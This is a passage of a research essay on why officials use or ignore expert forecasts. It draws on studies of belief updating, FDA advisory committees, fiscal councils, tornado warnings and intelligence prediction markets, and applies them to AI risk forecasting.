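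Officials may also respond differently to evidence they want to hear. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) tested this with 400 people, recruited mainly through workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21% were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations.

Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, saw invented study results that were randomly better or worse than they expected, and then revised their probabilities. In most of the tests, they gave more weight to good news than to bad, with a difference of 0.17 in one test. When Vivalt and Coville excluded everyone who had revised their estimates past the new results or away from them, that difference fell to about 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant. Hjort and colleagues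 looked for the same bias among Brazilian officials and found no sign of it.

Officials may differ on what counts as good news in an AI forecast. A minister who has promised light regulation may welcome a low estimate of risk, while the head of a new AI safety agency may welcome a high one because it justifies her budget. If officials give more weight to good news, the same forecast could move these two by different amounts even if they trusted the forecaster equally.

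### Forecasts with wide error bars

A reader should give a precise estimate more weight than an imprecise one. The correct weight for a reader who combines estimates by Bayes' rule, assuming that errors are independent and follow a bell curve, is

weight = (own uncertainty)² ÷ [(own uncertainty)² + (forecast's uncertainty)²]

Suppose an official expects AI-enabled fraud to cost $30 billion a year by 2030, give or take $8 billion. An outside panel forecasts $50 billion. If the panel's margin is also $8 billion, its forecast deserves a weight of 0.5. If the margin is $24 billion, the forecast deserves only 0.1. An official who neglects precision might treat that $24 billion margin as if it were $12 billion:

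| Panel's forecast | Weight | Official's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion ± $8 billion | 0.50 | $40 billion ± $5.7 billion |
| $50 billion ± $24 billion | 0.10 | $32 billion ± $7.6 billion |
| $50 billion ± $24 billion, treated as ± $12 billion | 0.31 | $36 billion ± $6.7 billion |

In the last row, the official has moved her estimate three times as far as she should and is too sure of the result. If an anti-fraud rule is worth its cost only when losses exceed $35 billion, her mistake changes the decision. Conversely, an official who treats all forecasts as moderately precise will give too little weight to a panel that has good evidence for a narrow range.

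Officials seem to give too little weight to a study's sample size. Under Bayes' rule, the ratio of the weight they put on a study to the weight they put on their own estimate should grow in proportion to the study's sample size, if nothing else affects its precision. The Colombian trial that Hjort and colleagues used had 10.9 times as many participants as the Jamaican one, but this ratio was only 1.8 times as high. Of two American trials, the larger had 37.9 times as many participants, and its ratio was 5.4 times as high.

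Vivalt and Coville tested responses to confidence intervals directly, but their evidence is weaker, because participants paid significantly too little attention to the interval's width in only one of three tests. They then used their estimates to simulate a reader's beliefs after six new studies. The simulated reader's 95% interval was 2.2 percentage points wide, 31% narrower than the 3.2 points for someone who followed Bayes' rule. The 31% figure is a projection from a model, not a measurement of overconfidence in actual participants.

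Officials may give less weight to a study's precision when they can see its results. Nakajima's education officials also chose between pairs of studies without knowing the results, and raising the sample from 500 students to 2,000 made them 10.9 percentage points more likely to choose a study. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 US local government employees tables comparing two programmes, with up to 15 features of the evidence for each, including the results. A large effect made a programme 28 points more likely to be recommended, while raising the sample from 20 people to 5,000 added only 3.2 points and statistical significance added 4.2.

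Large effects also made the evidence look better. Spohn and colleagues found that employees rated evaluations with large effects as more rigorous, even though the researchers had varied effect size and method independently. An AI forecast could benefit from the same mistake if officials took an alarming number as a sign of careful analysis. On the other hand, people in the laboratory discounted advice very far from their own estimates, so an extreme forecast might lose more than it gained. (The survey's response rate was only 0.7%, and 2.5% of respondents held elected office, so they may not be typical of officials and are certainly not typical of politicians.)

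Programmes with large effects were also over 10 points more likely to be recommended when the table gave the effect as a percentage change instead of a change in percentage points. A forecaster who thinks a risk will rise from 1% to 2% can truthfully call this a 100% increase or an increase of one percentage point, and officials may be more willing to act if they hear the first description.

Decision-makers give some weight to wide error bars when money is involved. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 participants to divide real funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one person's choices. Participants who saw wide intervals for cash transfers allocated 8.4 percentage points less of the money to them and 5.7 points more to research. An official who receives a very uncertain AI forecast may also commission another study.

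Forecasters can help by presenting uncertainty in a more familiar form. In a follow-up experiment, 877 online workers could bid for information of varying precision. They offered 22 tokens for the narrowest 95% interval and 17 for the widest, although the information was worth about 40 and 5 tokens to someone who used it correctly. They also offered more for 99% intervals than for 95% intervals that conveyed the same information. When they saw equivalent sample sizes instead of intervals, they offered between 26 and 15 tokens, which was closer to the correct values but still far off. An AI forecasting group could try reporting how many resolved questions its track record is based on, since officials may find that easier to interpret than an interval.

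### What officials remember six weeks later

Officials rarely make a decision on the day they read a forecast, so Nakajima asked the education officials for their predictions again after six weeks. Some of those who saw the researchers' forecast had also read a short explanation of its source. Charter schools with too many applicants admit children by lottery, so researchers can compare children who won a place with similar children who did not.

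| What officials saw | Weight on the same day | Weight after six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' forecast | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Researchers' forecast with explanation | 0.34 | 0.20 |

The explanation made no difference at first, but after six weeks officials who had read it gave the forecast almost three times as much weight. Nakajima suggests that much of the initial response to the forecast alone was not real learning. Officials may have repeated a number they had just seen.

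If the hypothetical agency's officials behaved like this, they would give either version more than the required weight of 0.11 on the first day. Six weeks later, only the forecast with an explanation would still get enough weight. If the agency averaged log-odds, the required weight would be 0.29, and neither version would get that much by then. This may matter for AI forecasts that reach officials as a single median in a headline or briefing note.

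A lottery is unusually easy to explain, though. An AI forecasting panel could describe how it chose and scored its members and what evidence persuaded them, but nobody can summarise the judgement behind a 3% chance of extinction as simply. Nakajima's result therefore supports explaining how a forecast was made, but it doesn't show that every explanation would work equally well.

The explanation also made officials more likely to cite research. When Nakajima asked what had informed their views on charter schools, 35% of those who had read the explanation used words such as "study" or "evidence", compared with 18% of those who had seen no forecast.

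Reading the explanation did not significantly change the officials' recommendations. They ranked charter schools against four other policy issues, knowing that their local education agency would consider the ranking. Those who had read the explanation and worked in districts like the one it described ranked charter schools only slightly higher. They had noticed the forecast, partly believed it and cited research more often, but they had not clearly acted on it, perhaps because other problems seemed more urgent.

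### From belief to policy

Hjort and colleagues provide the best evidence that information can change what a government does. At a 2016 convention for newly elected Brazilian mayors, they randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local instructor explained what an impact evaluation is, described trials in which reminders had increased payment, and gave the mayors a printed summary. Interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later.

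About 32% of municipalities in the control group used reminders. Attending the session raised adoption by 10.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 21 points. Only 38% of the invited mayors came, so the invitation raised adoption by about 4 points. The mayors who attended, and the tax officials who worked for them, also had more accurate beliefs about how well reminders work. Those beliefs lasted much longer than the six weeks in Nakajima's experiment, perhaps because the session explained the research and gave the mayors something to show their staff.

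Reminder letters are cheap, easy to send and likely to bring in money. Under the cost-loss rule, a mayor needs very little confidence in the evidence to try them, and can stop if they don't work. A forecast of AI-enabled crime might similarly influence an agency that is considering a reporting form for hospitals, but it would probably have much less influence on a decision to delay a company's most valuable product.

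The experiment also can't show how much the source's credibility contributed, because no group of mayors heard the same findings from an unknown organisation. The invitation came from a municipal association that mayors trusted, working with researchers from Columbia and Harvard. Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked just as well.

Officials also consider whether they can carry out a policy. In the survey by Spohn and colleagues, favourable political conditions raised a programme's chance of being recommended by 8.9 points compared with unfavourable ones. Compatibility with existing staff, budgets or programmes added 5.4 points, and low cost added 5.7 compared with high cost. The difference between a randomised experiment and a focus group was smaller, at 2.2 points, and not statistically significant. A forecaster with a modest reputation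 whose warning fits an existing programme may therefore have more influence than a famous one whose warning would require a new law.

Expert information can also change what legislators do publicly. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) describes a field experiment in which randomly chosen state legislators received research on pending bills. According to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the briefings made legislators more likely to cosponsor those bills. Cosponsoring a bill is a public commitment, though a smaller one than spending money or enforcing a rule. Other experiments with lobbyists have not found that expertise alone reliably changes what legislators do.

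The legislators who shared an office with those Zelizer briefed also changed their behaviour. Christian Fong, a political scientist, found a similar pattern in Congress. When members moved to a new committee mid-term, the colleagues with whom they usually cosponsored bills began voting with them more often on that committee's subjects. A legislator who has never read an AI forecast may therefore act on one because a better-informed colleague believed it, and may never learn who made it or how accurate their past forecasts were.

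## Records of public bodies that receive nonbinding expert advice and warnings

Most of these experiments observed officials making a single decision. Some public bodies have received nonbinding expert advice for decades, and researchers have counted how often they followed it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines, has one of the clearest records. Before a difficult decision, it can convene an advisory committee of outside experts, who discuss the evidence in public and usually vote. The FDA does not have to follow their advice.

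Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, reviewed 409 committee meetings on human drugs held between 2010 and 2021. By the end of November 2022, the FDA's actions matched 262 of the 298 votes they could compare, or 88%. For votes on new drugs, the result depends on when the counting stops:

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA in agreement one year later | FDA in agreement by November 2022 |
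|---|---|---|
| In favour | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

(The last column leaves out eight votes that a later vote replaced.)

In Daval and colleagues' figures, the FDA had departed from 30 committee recommendations one year after the vote, and in 22 of those cases it was stricter than the committee. By November 2022 it had approved 20 drugs against the committee's advice and was still withholding approval from only five that the committee had supported. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covered 376 votes on drugs and medical devices from 2008 to 2015. It found disagreement in 22% of cases, with the FDA stricter in three-quarters of them. This seems to conflict with the November 2022 figures, probably because the earlier study stopped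 counting after one year, when Daval and colleagues' figures give almost the same proportion, 22 out of 30.

When the FDA approved a drug after a negative vote by its advisers, it took a median of 700 days, compared with 74 days after a positive vote. New evidence may have arrived by then, so a late approval doesn't always mean that the FDA ignored its advisers, though it usually didn't call the committee back to review that evidence.

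### Agreement and influence at the FDA

An agreement rate of 88% does not by itself show that committees influence the FDA. Committees usually vote yes and the FDA usually approves, so on new drugs they would have agreed about 62% of the time even if their decisions had been unrelated. Both also read the same trial results. If the committee and the FDA's staff each reached the right answer on just under 94% of drugs, and made their mistakes independently, they would agree 88% of the time even if neither influenced the other.

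Daval and colleagues accept that persuasion is only one explanation. Advisers may be good at predicting what the FDA would do anyway, or the FDA may organise the committee in a way that favours the decision it wants.

The size of the majority doesn't show whether the advice influenced the FDA either. Lavertu and Weimer (2011), in *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs*, found that a larger share of yes votes was associated with more likely and faster approval, and Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA disagreed with its committees more often after close votes. The FDA may have given more weight to united committees, but strong trial results would also produce lopsided votes and quick approvals. Similarly, the FDA approved all six drugs that lost a first vote and won a second, but the companies may have come back with better data.

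The informative cases are those in which an advisory committee rejects the opinion that FDA reviewers published before its meeting. BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA's bid to renew trust* describes one such case from 2026. FDA reviewers argued that the main trial of RP1, a melanoma treatment, was "not interpretable", but the committee voted 10–3 to approve the treatment. The FDA's deadline passed without a decision. A count of how the FDA ruled in all such cases would measure the committees' influence much better than the overall agreement rate.

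### Whose reputation matters

Committee members are presumed to be credible. The FDA appoints most of them for their medical, statistical or scientific qualifications, not on the basis of scores for their past votes.

Comparing the permanent and temporary members of FDA advisory committees gives a rough test of whether the agency listens more to advisers it knows well. About half of the voters are permanent members, who generally serve for several years, and the rest are temporary members, who join particular meetings because of their expertise. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two groups across 88 meetings. The FDA's action matched the temporary members' recommendation 87.5% of the time and the permanent members' 80.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In 18 meetings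 the action matched only one group's recommendation, and in 12 of those it was the temporary members'. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in four. This is a weak test, because the FDA may choose temporary members whose views it likes, but it provides no evidence that long service gives advisers more influence.

*Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023) describes how the FDA also uses committees to lend credibility to its decisions, and how its reputation suffers when it overrules them without a good explanation. In 2020, ten members of a committee voted against the evidence that the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab was effective, one was uncertain and none voted in favour. The FDA approved the drug in 2021, and Daval and Kesselheim consider the outcry from medical and legal experts unprecedented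 in the agency's history.

An agency that fears such an outcry might follow a committee it doesn't believe, and so act on the advice without completing the second step of uptake. But the fear may not be very strong, since Zhang and colleagues found no association between media coverage and how often the FDA disagreed with its committees.

Procedure helps the FDA's advisory committees a great deal. They answer a specific question shortly before a decision, with access to the evidence, and the law requires the FDA to document its reasons for accepting or rejecting their recommendations. But the FDA usually decides whether to convene a committee, and its staff write the questions. The agency doesn't routinely publish its reasons, and it gives no public response if it turns the drug down.

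The FDA can avoid publicly disagreeing with its advisory committees by not consulting them. Committees reviewed 59% of the new drugs it approved in 2011 and 6% of those it approved in 2021, although the FDA still followed most of the votes it requested.

More recently, the FDA has consulted its advisory committees even less often. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that, by the investment bank Jefferies's count, the agency went against three of seven votes in 2025, compared with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024. Seven votes are too few to prove a change, because an agency that still went against 16% of votes would go against three or more of seven about once in 11 years. The drop in meetings is clearer. Manalac (2026) reports in *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* that no committee considered a drug application between July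 2025 and 30 April 2026. In September 2025, the head of the FDA's drug centre had said of such meetings, "I don't think they're needed." The advisers were as qualified as before, but they had no influence on applications they weren't asked to review.

### Fiscal councils and government budgets

Fiscal councils are independent public bodies that prepare or assess the economic forecasts behind a government's budget. Governments are often tempted to make these forecasts too optimistic. For example, if tax revenue is 40% of the economy and grows at the same rate, a finance minister who overestimates growth by one percentage point can plan to spend an extra 0.4% of national income without announcing a larger deficit. The shortfall appears only later.

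Fiscal councils seem to make these forecasts more accurate. Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2019) found that forecasts were more accurate and possibly less optimistic where there was a council, and that governments there complied more with fiscal rules such as deficit limits. They call their evidence tentative, partly because many councils were new and differed greatly from one another. Governments that set up councils may also have cared more about honest budgeting to begin with.

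*Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) addresses part of that problem using budget projections from 55 European and Latin American countries between 1998 and 2019. Because countries introduced councils in different years, the paper can compare the change in a country that has just introduced a council with the change over the same period in countries that haven't. Errors fell for forecasts of economic growth, government revenue and government spending. The comparison could still mislead if governments tended to introduce councils together with other budget reforms.

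The reason the errors fell is less clear. A new council has no track record, so any improvement in its first year must come from something else, such as its legal mandate, its members' standing or the prospect of public criticism. Improvement that grew as the council built up a record of accurate forecasts would be better evidence that its reputation contributed. An average across all years can't distinguish the effect of reputation from that of the other factors.

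A council may also have its largest effect before it publishes anything. A finance ministry that expects criticism can lower its growth forecast in advance, leaving the council nothing to correct. A count of the times the government publicly gave way would not include these cases.

Better forecasts don't guarantee different budgets, because a minister can accept a lower growth figure and still borrow more. Compliance with fiscal rules is therefore a more direct measure of action than forecast accuracy, but the evidence on compliance is more tentative.

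*How visible are independent fiscal institutions in public debate?*, a paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, recommends that European fiscal councils share communication strategies to increase their impact. Councils get more press coverage when budgets slip, but that coverage correlates only weakly with later changes in policy. This doesn't prove that publicity is useless, because journalists write about councils most when governments are already behaving badly.

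Some governments have a "comply or explain" duty, which requires them to follow the council's assessment or publicly justify not doing so. The advice remains nonbinding, but in terms of the cost-loss rule, the duty adds a burden to inaction, whatever the forecaster's record.

*Constitutional role of independent fiscal institutions in the Eurozone*, a legal study of France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, argues that fiscal councils could help parliaments regain control over budgets if they provide reliable information and comply-or-explain arrangements are in place. A council inside the executive that lacks autonomy could weaken parliament further. The constitutional argument is plausible, but the study doesn't measure budgets, and evidence that a comply-or-explain duty changes them by itself is hard to find.

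### Tornado warnings and false alarms

A forecaster who warns of disasters will often be wrong, and people may stop listening. Tornado warnings are a good test of this "cry wolf" effect because about 75% of those in the United States are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019). They also let researchers largely separate the effect of past accuracy from that of official standing, because the National Weather Service issues the warnings everywhere but its false-alarm rate differs from place to place.

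The studies disagree about whether those differences matter. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) examined how tornado casualties from 1986 onwards varied with local false-alarm rates. They concluded that a higher recent local rate "significantly increases tornado fatalities and injuries", as quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

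Lim and colleagues instead surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern states about how they respond to warnings. Neither the actual false-alarm rate in a resident's county nor the number of warnings predicted whether the resident took protective action. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their estimates of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. Those who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

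It isn't obvious which study to believe. Deaths and injuries are what matter, and people may misreport what they do in a storm. But false-alarm rates could be high in places that are dangerous for other reasons, and it is difficult to see how residents could react to a rate they don't know, though they might react to a recent false alarm they remember or to complaints from neighbours. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) leans towards the cry-wolf view. It advises that when a hazard has many false alarms, warnings about it become less effective over time at triggering early action, and that the agency can limit the damage by being open.

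Issuing fewer warnings would make forecasters miss more tornadoes, but they can include probabilities in their warnings instead. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found that people were more likely to trust and follow weather warnings that included a probability, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). If the roads stay clear, a forecaster who gave a 30% chance of ice hasn't clearly failed, as one who simply predicted ice would have.

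Sheltering from a tornado takes a family perhaps half an hour, so people may tolerate three false alarms in every four warnings. An AI company that had delayed three releases because of false alarms would probably be less willing to delay a fourth.

### Warnings of war

Officials who receive warnings of war or mass atrocities face more serious consequences and fewer clear outcomes. In *Warning about War*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) examine why only some of these warnings are noticed and believed, and why officials sometimes fail to act on warnings they believe. Forecasts go through nearly the same steps of being noticed, believed and acted on.

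Meyer and colleagues argue that a warning's success depends on the kind of conflict, the political context, and the relationship between the source and the recipient. They think too much of the blame falls on recipients when failures are explained, as they commonly are, by governments lacking the political will to prevent wars however good the warning. A source's reputation also depends partly on its relationship with the recipient. A human rights group might have a long history of useful contact with a foreign ministry's Africa desk and be unknown to the same government's defence ministry.

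The disagreement matters to forecasters because they can improve a relationship or a message more easily than they can change a government's priorities. However, the two explanations overlap. If a minister ignores a warning because intervening would lose votes, one researcher could call it a lack of will and another an unfavourable political context.

In *How to warn*, Meyer and Otto (2016) add that researchers often confuse warnings with the signs a warning might use. A diplomat's report that a militia is buying weapons is a sign of danger. It becomes a warning if she adds that the militia will probably attack a minority within weeks and that her government could still deter it. A chart of rising AI benchmark scores is likewise only a sign until someone forecasts what will follow from it.

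Hindsight can make ignored warnings look better than they were, and *Warning about War* devotes a chapter to this problem. If an aid organisation warned of war in ten countries and war broke out in one, investigators would find the accurate warning in the files and ask why nobody acted. But the officials would have received all ten, so a fair test of the warnings would also count the nine false alarms.

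Meyer and colleagues also distinguish warnings from within a government from "outside-in" warnings from sources such as campaign groups and journalists. An insider has official standing, but she may also see secret intelligence and know when the next decision is due. If officials listen to her more, we can't conclude that her standing is the reason.

### How AI forecasters compare

Independent AI forecasting groups most resemble the outsiders who warn of war. Official bodies such as the EU's panel of AI experts are exceptions.

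| Source of advice | Official role | Linked to a scheduled decision | Recipient must respond | When outcomes are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA committees | Yes | Yes | Must record its reasons, but often not publish them | Years later, if at all |
| Fiscal councils | Yes | Yes, the budget | In some countries | Within a year or two |
| Tornado warnings | Yes | No, but they call for immediate action | No | Within hours |
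| Outside warnings of war | No | Rarely | No | Months or years later |
| Independent AI forecasters | No | Rarely | No | Months for benchmarks, possibly never for catastrophes |

AI forecasters have one advantage over the FDA's committees in that they often give probabilities. A committee's 8–5 vote for a drug doesn't mean the drug has a 62% chance of working, so nobody can calculate a Brier score from it. An AI panel can build a record from its benchmark forecasts, as a fiscal council does from its growth forecasts.

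AI forecasters usually publish when their work is ready, for whoever is interested, and no official has to respond. A better track record won't change this, but a regulator could do so without a new law by asking a panel for a forecast before each major decision and promising to publish a written response.

The regulator should fix the schedule for consulting the panel in advance, because otherwise it could stop asking whenever it expected an unwelcome answer. It should also publish its own estimate before it sees the panel's. If the hypothetical agency had published an estimate of 1%, received the panel's 10% and then explained why it had settled on 3%, anyone could calculate that it had given the panel a weight of 0.22. No one can calculate that weight from the FDA's records for any of the 409 meetings.

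## Testimony from officials and forecasters on why forecasts go unused

Unlike the FDA's advisory committees, AI forecasters rarely get to answer a specific question shortly before a decision. Several people who have tried to bring forecasts into government think this difference matters more than the forecasters' credibility. If they are right, officials would ignore even a panel with an excellent record when it answered the wrong question or gave an answer they couldn't use.

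*Why forecasting fails decision makers* (2026) is the bluntest version of this view. The essay is by the executive director of the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, which runs forecasting projects for governments and AI companies. He was previously a senior policy adviser at HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, where he led the team working on the economic and financial response to the war in Ukraine.

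He says senior officials often don't know which risks to look at. Forecasters spend weeks perfecting the wording of a question and much less time finding out what a department needs to know. People who build AI forecasting tools, some of them in government, told him their users wanted help choosing questions more than probabilities.

He also says decision-makers don't care whether one forecaster is 2% more accurate than another. He thinks numbers are useful mainly because they expose disagreement. Two officials may both call an event "likely" and discover they are 40 percentage points apart only when they write down probabilities.

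Small differences do matter for rare disasters, though. The hypothetical agency with a 2% threshold should buy its $200 million measure if the chance of an attack is 3%, but not if it is 1%. An official who dismisses single-digit differences could get that decision wrong.

The Swift Centre's director expects a minister's private office or a senior official to send back a percentage forecast as too technical, so even a useful one may never reach the minister. He recalls ministers who couldn't read a graph properly. He would be satisfied if a forecast led to a better-reasoned memo, even if the final advice looked the same. If forecasts usually influence advice in this way, a minister could act on one without realizing it.

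He has an interest in this diagnosis because his organisation sells help with using forecasts. He complains that funders put tens of millions of dollars into platforms and research while he couldn't get money for training that British officials wanted. But he also observes that organisations in the effective altruism movement, which champions forecasting, also struggle to use it in their own decisions. A lack of credibility can't easily explain this, since these organisations presumably already trust forecasters.

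### Explanations and options

Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because a probability alone is little help in choosing a measure. They recommend asking how AI timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic policies, and using the answers in scenario planning. They also want agencies to choose in advance which developments would make them reconsider their plans, such as an AI system completing, without human help, a software project that takes several weeks. In their experience, this kind of planning usually happens only when senior officials direct it.

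Karger said at the Harvard Kennedy School panel that researchers often start with the academic literature when they should start with the questions policymakers care about. Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, told the same audience that disaster officials should measure success by the harm they avoid, such as 4,000 deaths instead of 100,000. An official with that goal needs to know both how likely the disaster is and how the death toll depends on the response.

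The superforecaster Michael Story, whom the Institute for Progress quotes, recalled Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser early in the Covid-19 pandemic, saying that some of the most useful material he circulated in government was qualitative information about what was going on, not forecasts. Cummings apparently valued explanations because an official who understands how a virus spreads can think through a measure that no forecaster was asked about. The remark is second-hand, however, and "some of the most useful" does not rule out that forecasts were useful too.

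### A bare probability and a conditional forecast

A conditional forecast is an estimate of what will happen if someone takes a stated action or a stated event occurs. Suppose the panel tells the hypothetical agency only that there is a 10% chance of a serious AI-enabled attack, which would cost $10 billion. The agency has $200 million to spend and is choosing between security tests before AI models are released and a public awareness campaign. The 10% doesn't help it choose. These conditional forecasts (also invented) do:

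| Agency's choice | Chance of attack | Expected loss | Cost of measure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | $1 billion | None | $1 billion |
| Security tests | 4% | $400 million | $200 million | $600 million |
| Awareness campaign | 9% | $900 million | $200 million | $1.1 billion |

The agency should pay for the tests, but running the campaign would be worse than doing nothing. The bare forecast supplied only one term in the cost-loss rule, the probability of harm, p. The conditional forecasts also supply e, the share of the loss that each measure prevents, which is 0.6 for the tests and 0.1 for the campaign.

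The wording of a conditional question needs care, because governments tend to act when danger is high. Suppose AI is equally likely to prove dangerous, with a 16% chance of an attack, or fairly safe, with a 4% chance. A new law would cut either figure by a quarter. Parliament has an 80% chance of passing it if AI proves dangerous and a 20% chance if it doesn't. An accurate forecaster would then put the chance of an attack at 10.2% if the law passes and 6.4% if it fails. An official could easily conclude that the law increases the risk, when in fact it reduces it. To avoid this, the agency could ask forecasters to imagine that parliament decides by coin toss.

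Conditional forecasts are also harder to score. Once the agency has paid for the tests, nobody can learn whether the attack would have happened without them. A panel can't easily build a record of predicting what policies do unless similar agencies make different choices. Officials therefore have the least evidence about the accuracy of the forecasts that would help them most.

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive also thinks conditional forecasts are often the most helpful kind, such as forecasts of how far various safeguards would reduce cyber risk from AI. The chief executive was replying to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), in which a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold argued that close to $100 million of funding from effective altruists had produced little evidence of better decisions. The chief executive answered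 that the institute has informed AI companies' policies and advised senior US national security officials, but readers can't check this because the institute can't share many of the details.

### Forecasts without a political plan

In *Powerless Predictions*, written the month after *AI 2027* came out, Leicht argued that even the advocacy groups closest to AI forecasters make little use of their forecasts. In his view, many people predict AI progress and many lobby for policies, but hardly anyone works out what the predictions mean for political strategy.

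Leicht's examples come from the campaigns for AI safety in 2023 and 2024. Advocates backed laws that applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and that measure became less precise as the technology changed. They also failed to foresee that economic interests would turn governments away from safety and that the issue would become partisan. Leicht thinks they could have anticipated these changes if they had taken their own predictions more seriously. But he doesn't cite a forecast that got them right, so the changes may look more predictable in hindsight than they were.

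Leicht expects politicians to act on AI mainly in brief periods after a shock, such as the first major misuse or visible job losses. He wants each advocacy group to bet on one such shock and prepare for it, even though a wrong bet could make the group nearly obsolete. A group that expects job losses, for example, would ally with trade unions now.

In Leicht's account, a group earns credibility by visible commitment to an issue. It has to start early because politicians will doubt a group that takes up an issue only after it becomes news. He adds that advocates have already lost some credibility by exaggerating near-term harms.

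### The US intelligence community's prediction market

American intelligence agencies had their own forecasting system for a decade but hardly used its forecasts. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) investigated why in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*. The system was a prediction market, in which people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so a share's price indicates how likely traders think the event is. It opened on a classified network in 2010, used points instead of money, and collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited it.

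The market closed in 2020 because no agency would take responsibility for it. The National Intelligence Council took it over for a time, then returned it to IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside their research mandate, and the funding ran out. IARPA had also paid for the tournament that identified the superforecasters, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to use forecasts from such polls in finished reports.

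Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about these programmes, and sorted their explanations into five categories:

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, such as no incentive for analysts and no responsible office | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Lack of awareness that the forecasts were accurate | 48% |
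| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Methods that people couldn't follow | 8% |

Almost half of the interviewees raised credibility as a problem. One former analyst had assumed the market was for "people who were bored" and "did not have an actual job". Another interviewee said most readers of intelligence found the percentages too "squishy" to act on. But an interviewee who stressed relevance doubted that many important decisions depended on whether a probability was 20% or 40%.

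The percentages are only a rough guide. Samotin and colleagues mainly asked interviewees how to make new forecasting programmes permanent, which invites answers about budgets and offices. They also found many of the interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, and they caution that their results reflect perceptions, not causes.

One interviewee speculated that middle-ranking officials disliked the market because it could create a record of their mistakes. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* reports Tetlock's similar suggestion that US agencies had no active tournaments because earlier ones had shown how inaccurate experienced professionals were. If so, a better track record could make a forecasting programme less welcome to the people who have to adopt it.

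Others may have had good reason to doubt the market. A 2018 study found the market more accurate than traditional intelligence reports, but the researchers had to ask five analysts to infer probabilities from the reports. *Too soon to tell* (Mandel, 2019) disputes the study's conclusion.

Most of the interviewees who mentioned a lack of interest thought a single powerful sponsor could overcome it. If a senior official asked to see the crowd's forecast, analysts would have a reason to include it. One interviewee thought a few stories of forecasts that had changed important decisions would win over more analysts than any rigorous study of accuracy. Sixty percent of interviewees also wanted to require analysts to mention the forecasts and explain any disagreement, much like the comply-or-explain duty for fiscal councils. Opponents feared that analysts would treat this as a formality.

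### Cosmic Bazaar

The British government started its own forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020 to improve its intelligence analysis. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies predicting events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan or the spread of Covid-19. In its first year, 1,300 people made more than 10,000 forecasts.

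The one public example of its influence dates from October 2020, when responses to a question about Mozambique suggested that the risk of jihadist activity was greater than officials had thought. According to The Economist, this prompted others to look more closely, and the higher risk later proved real. A closer look requires little effort, so officials needed very little confidence in the forecast to take one.

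By February 2023 Cosmic Bazaar involved about 2,000 forecasters, according to INFER (2023). INFER, an American forecasting programme that has since become the RAND Forecasting Initiative, had agreed to compare results with Cosmic Bazaar on science and technology questions. The Swift Centre's director says the UK has closed its "internal forecasting market", presumably Cosmic Bazaar, but gives no date or reason. The market's results were not public, so outsiders can't tell whether inaccuracy, irrelevance or a budget cut is the most likely explanation.

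### Forecasts that Czech ministries asked for

A Czech project tried what Karger recommends by starting with officials' questions. According to its *Czech forecasting project summary*, the think tank Czech Priorities had already used a state-funded tournament to assemble a team of 60 expert forecasters. Between October 2022 and March 2023 it ran another tournament with 54 questions, almost all written with 16 public institutions and ministry departments. The topics included demand for teachers, personal insolvency and housing for Ukrainian refugees. The institutions then received reports with the forecasts and the reasoning behind them.

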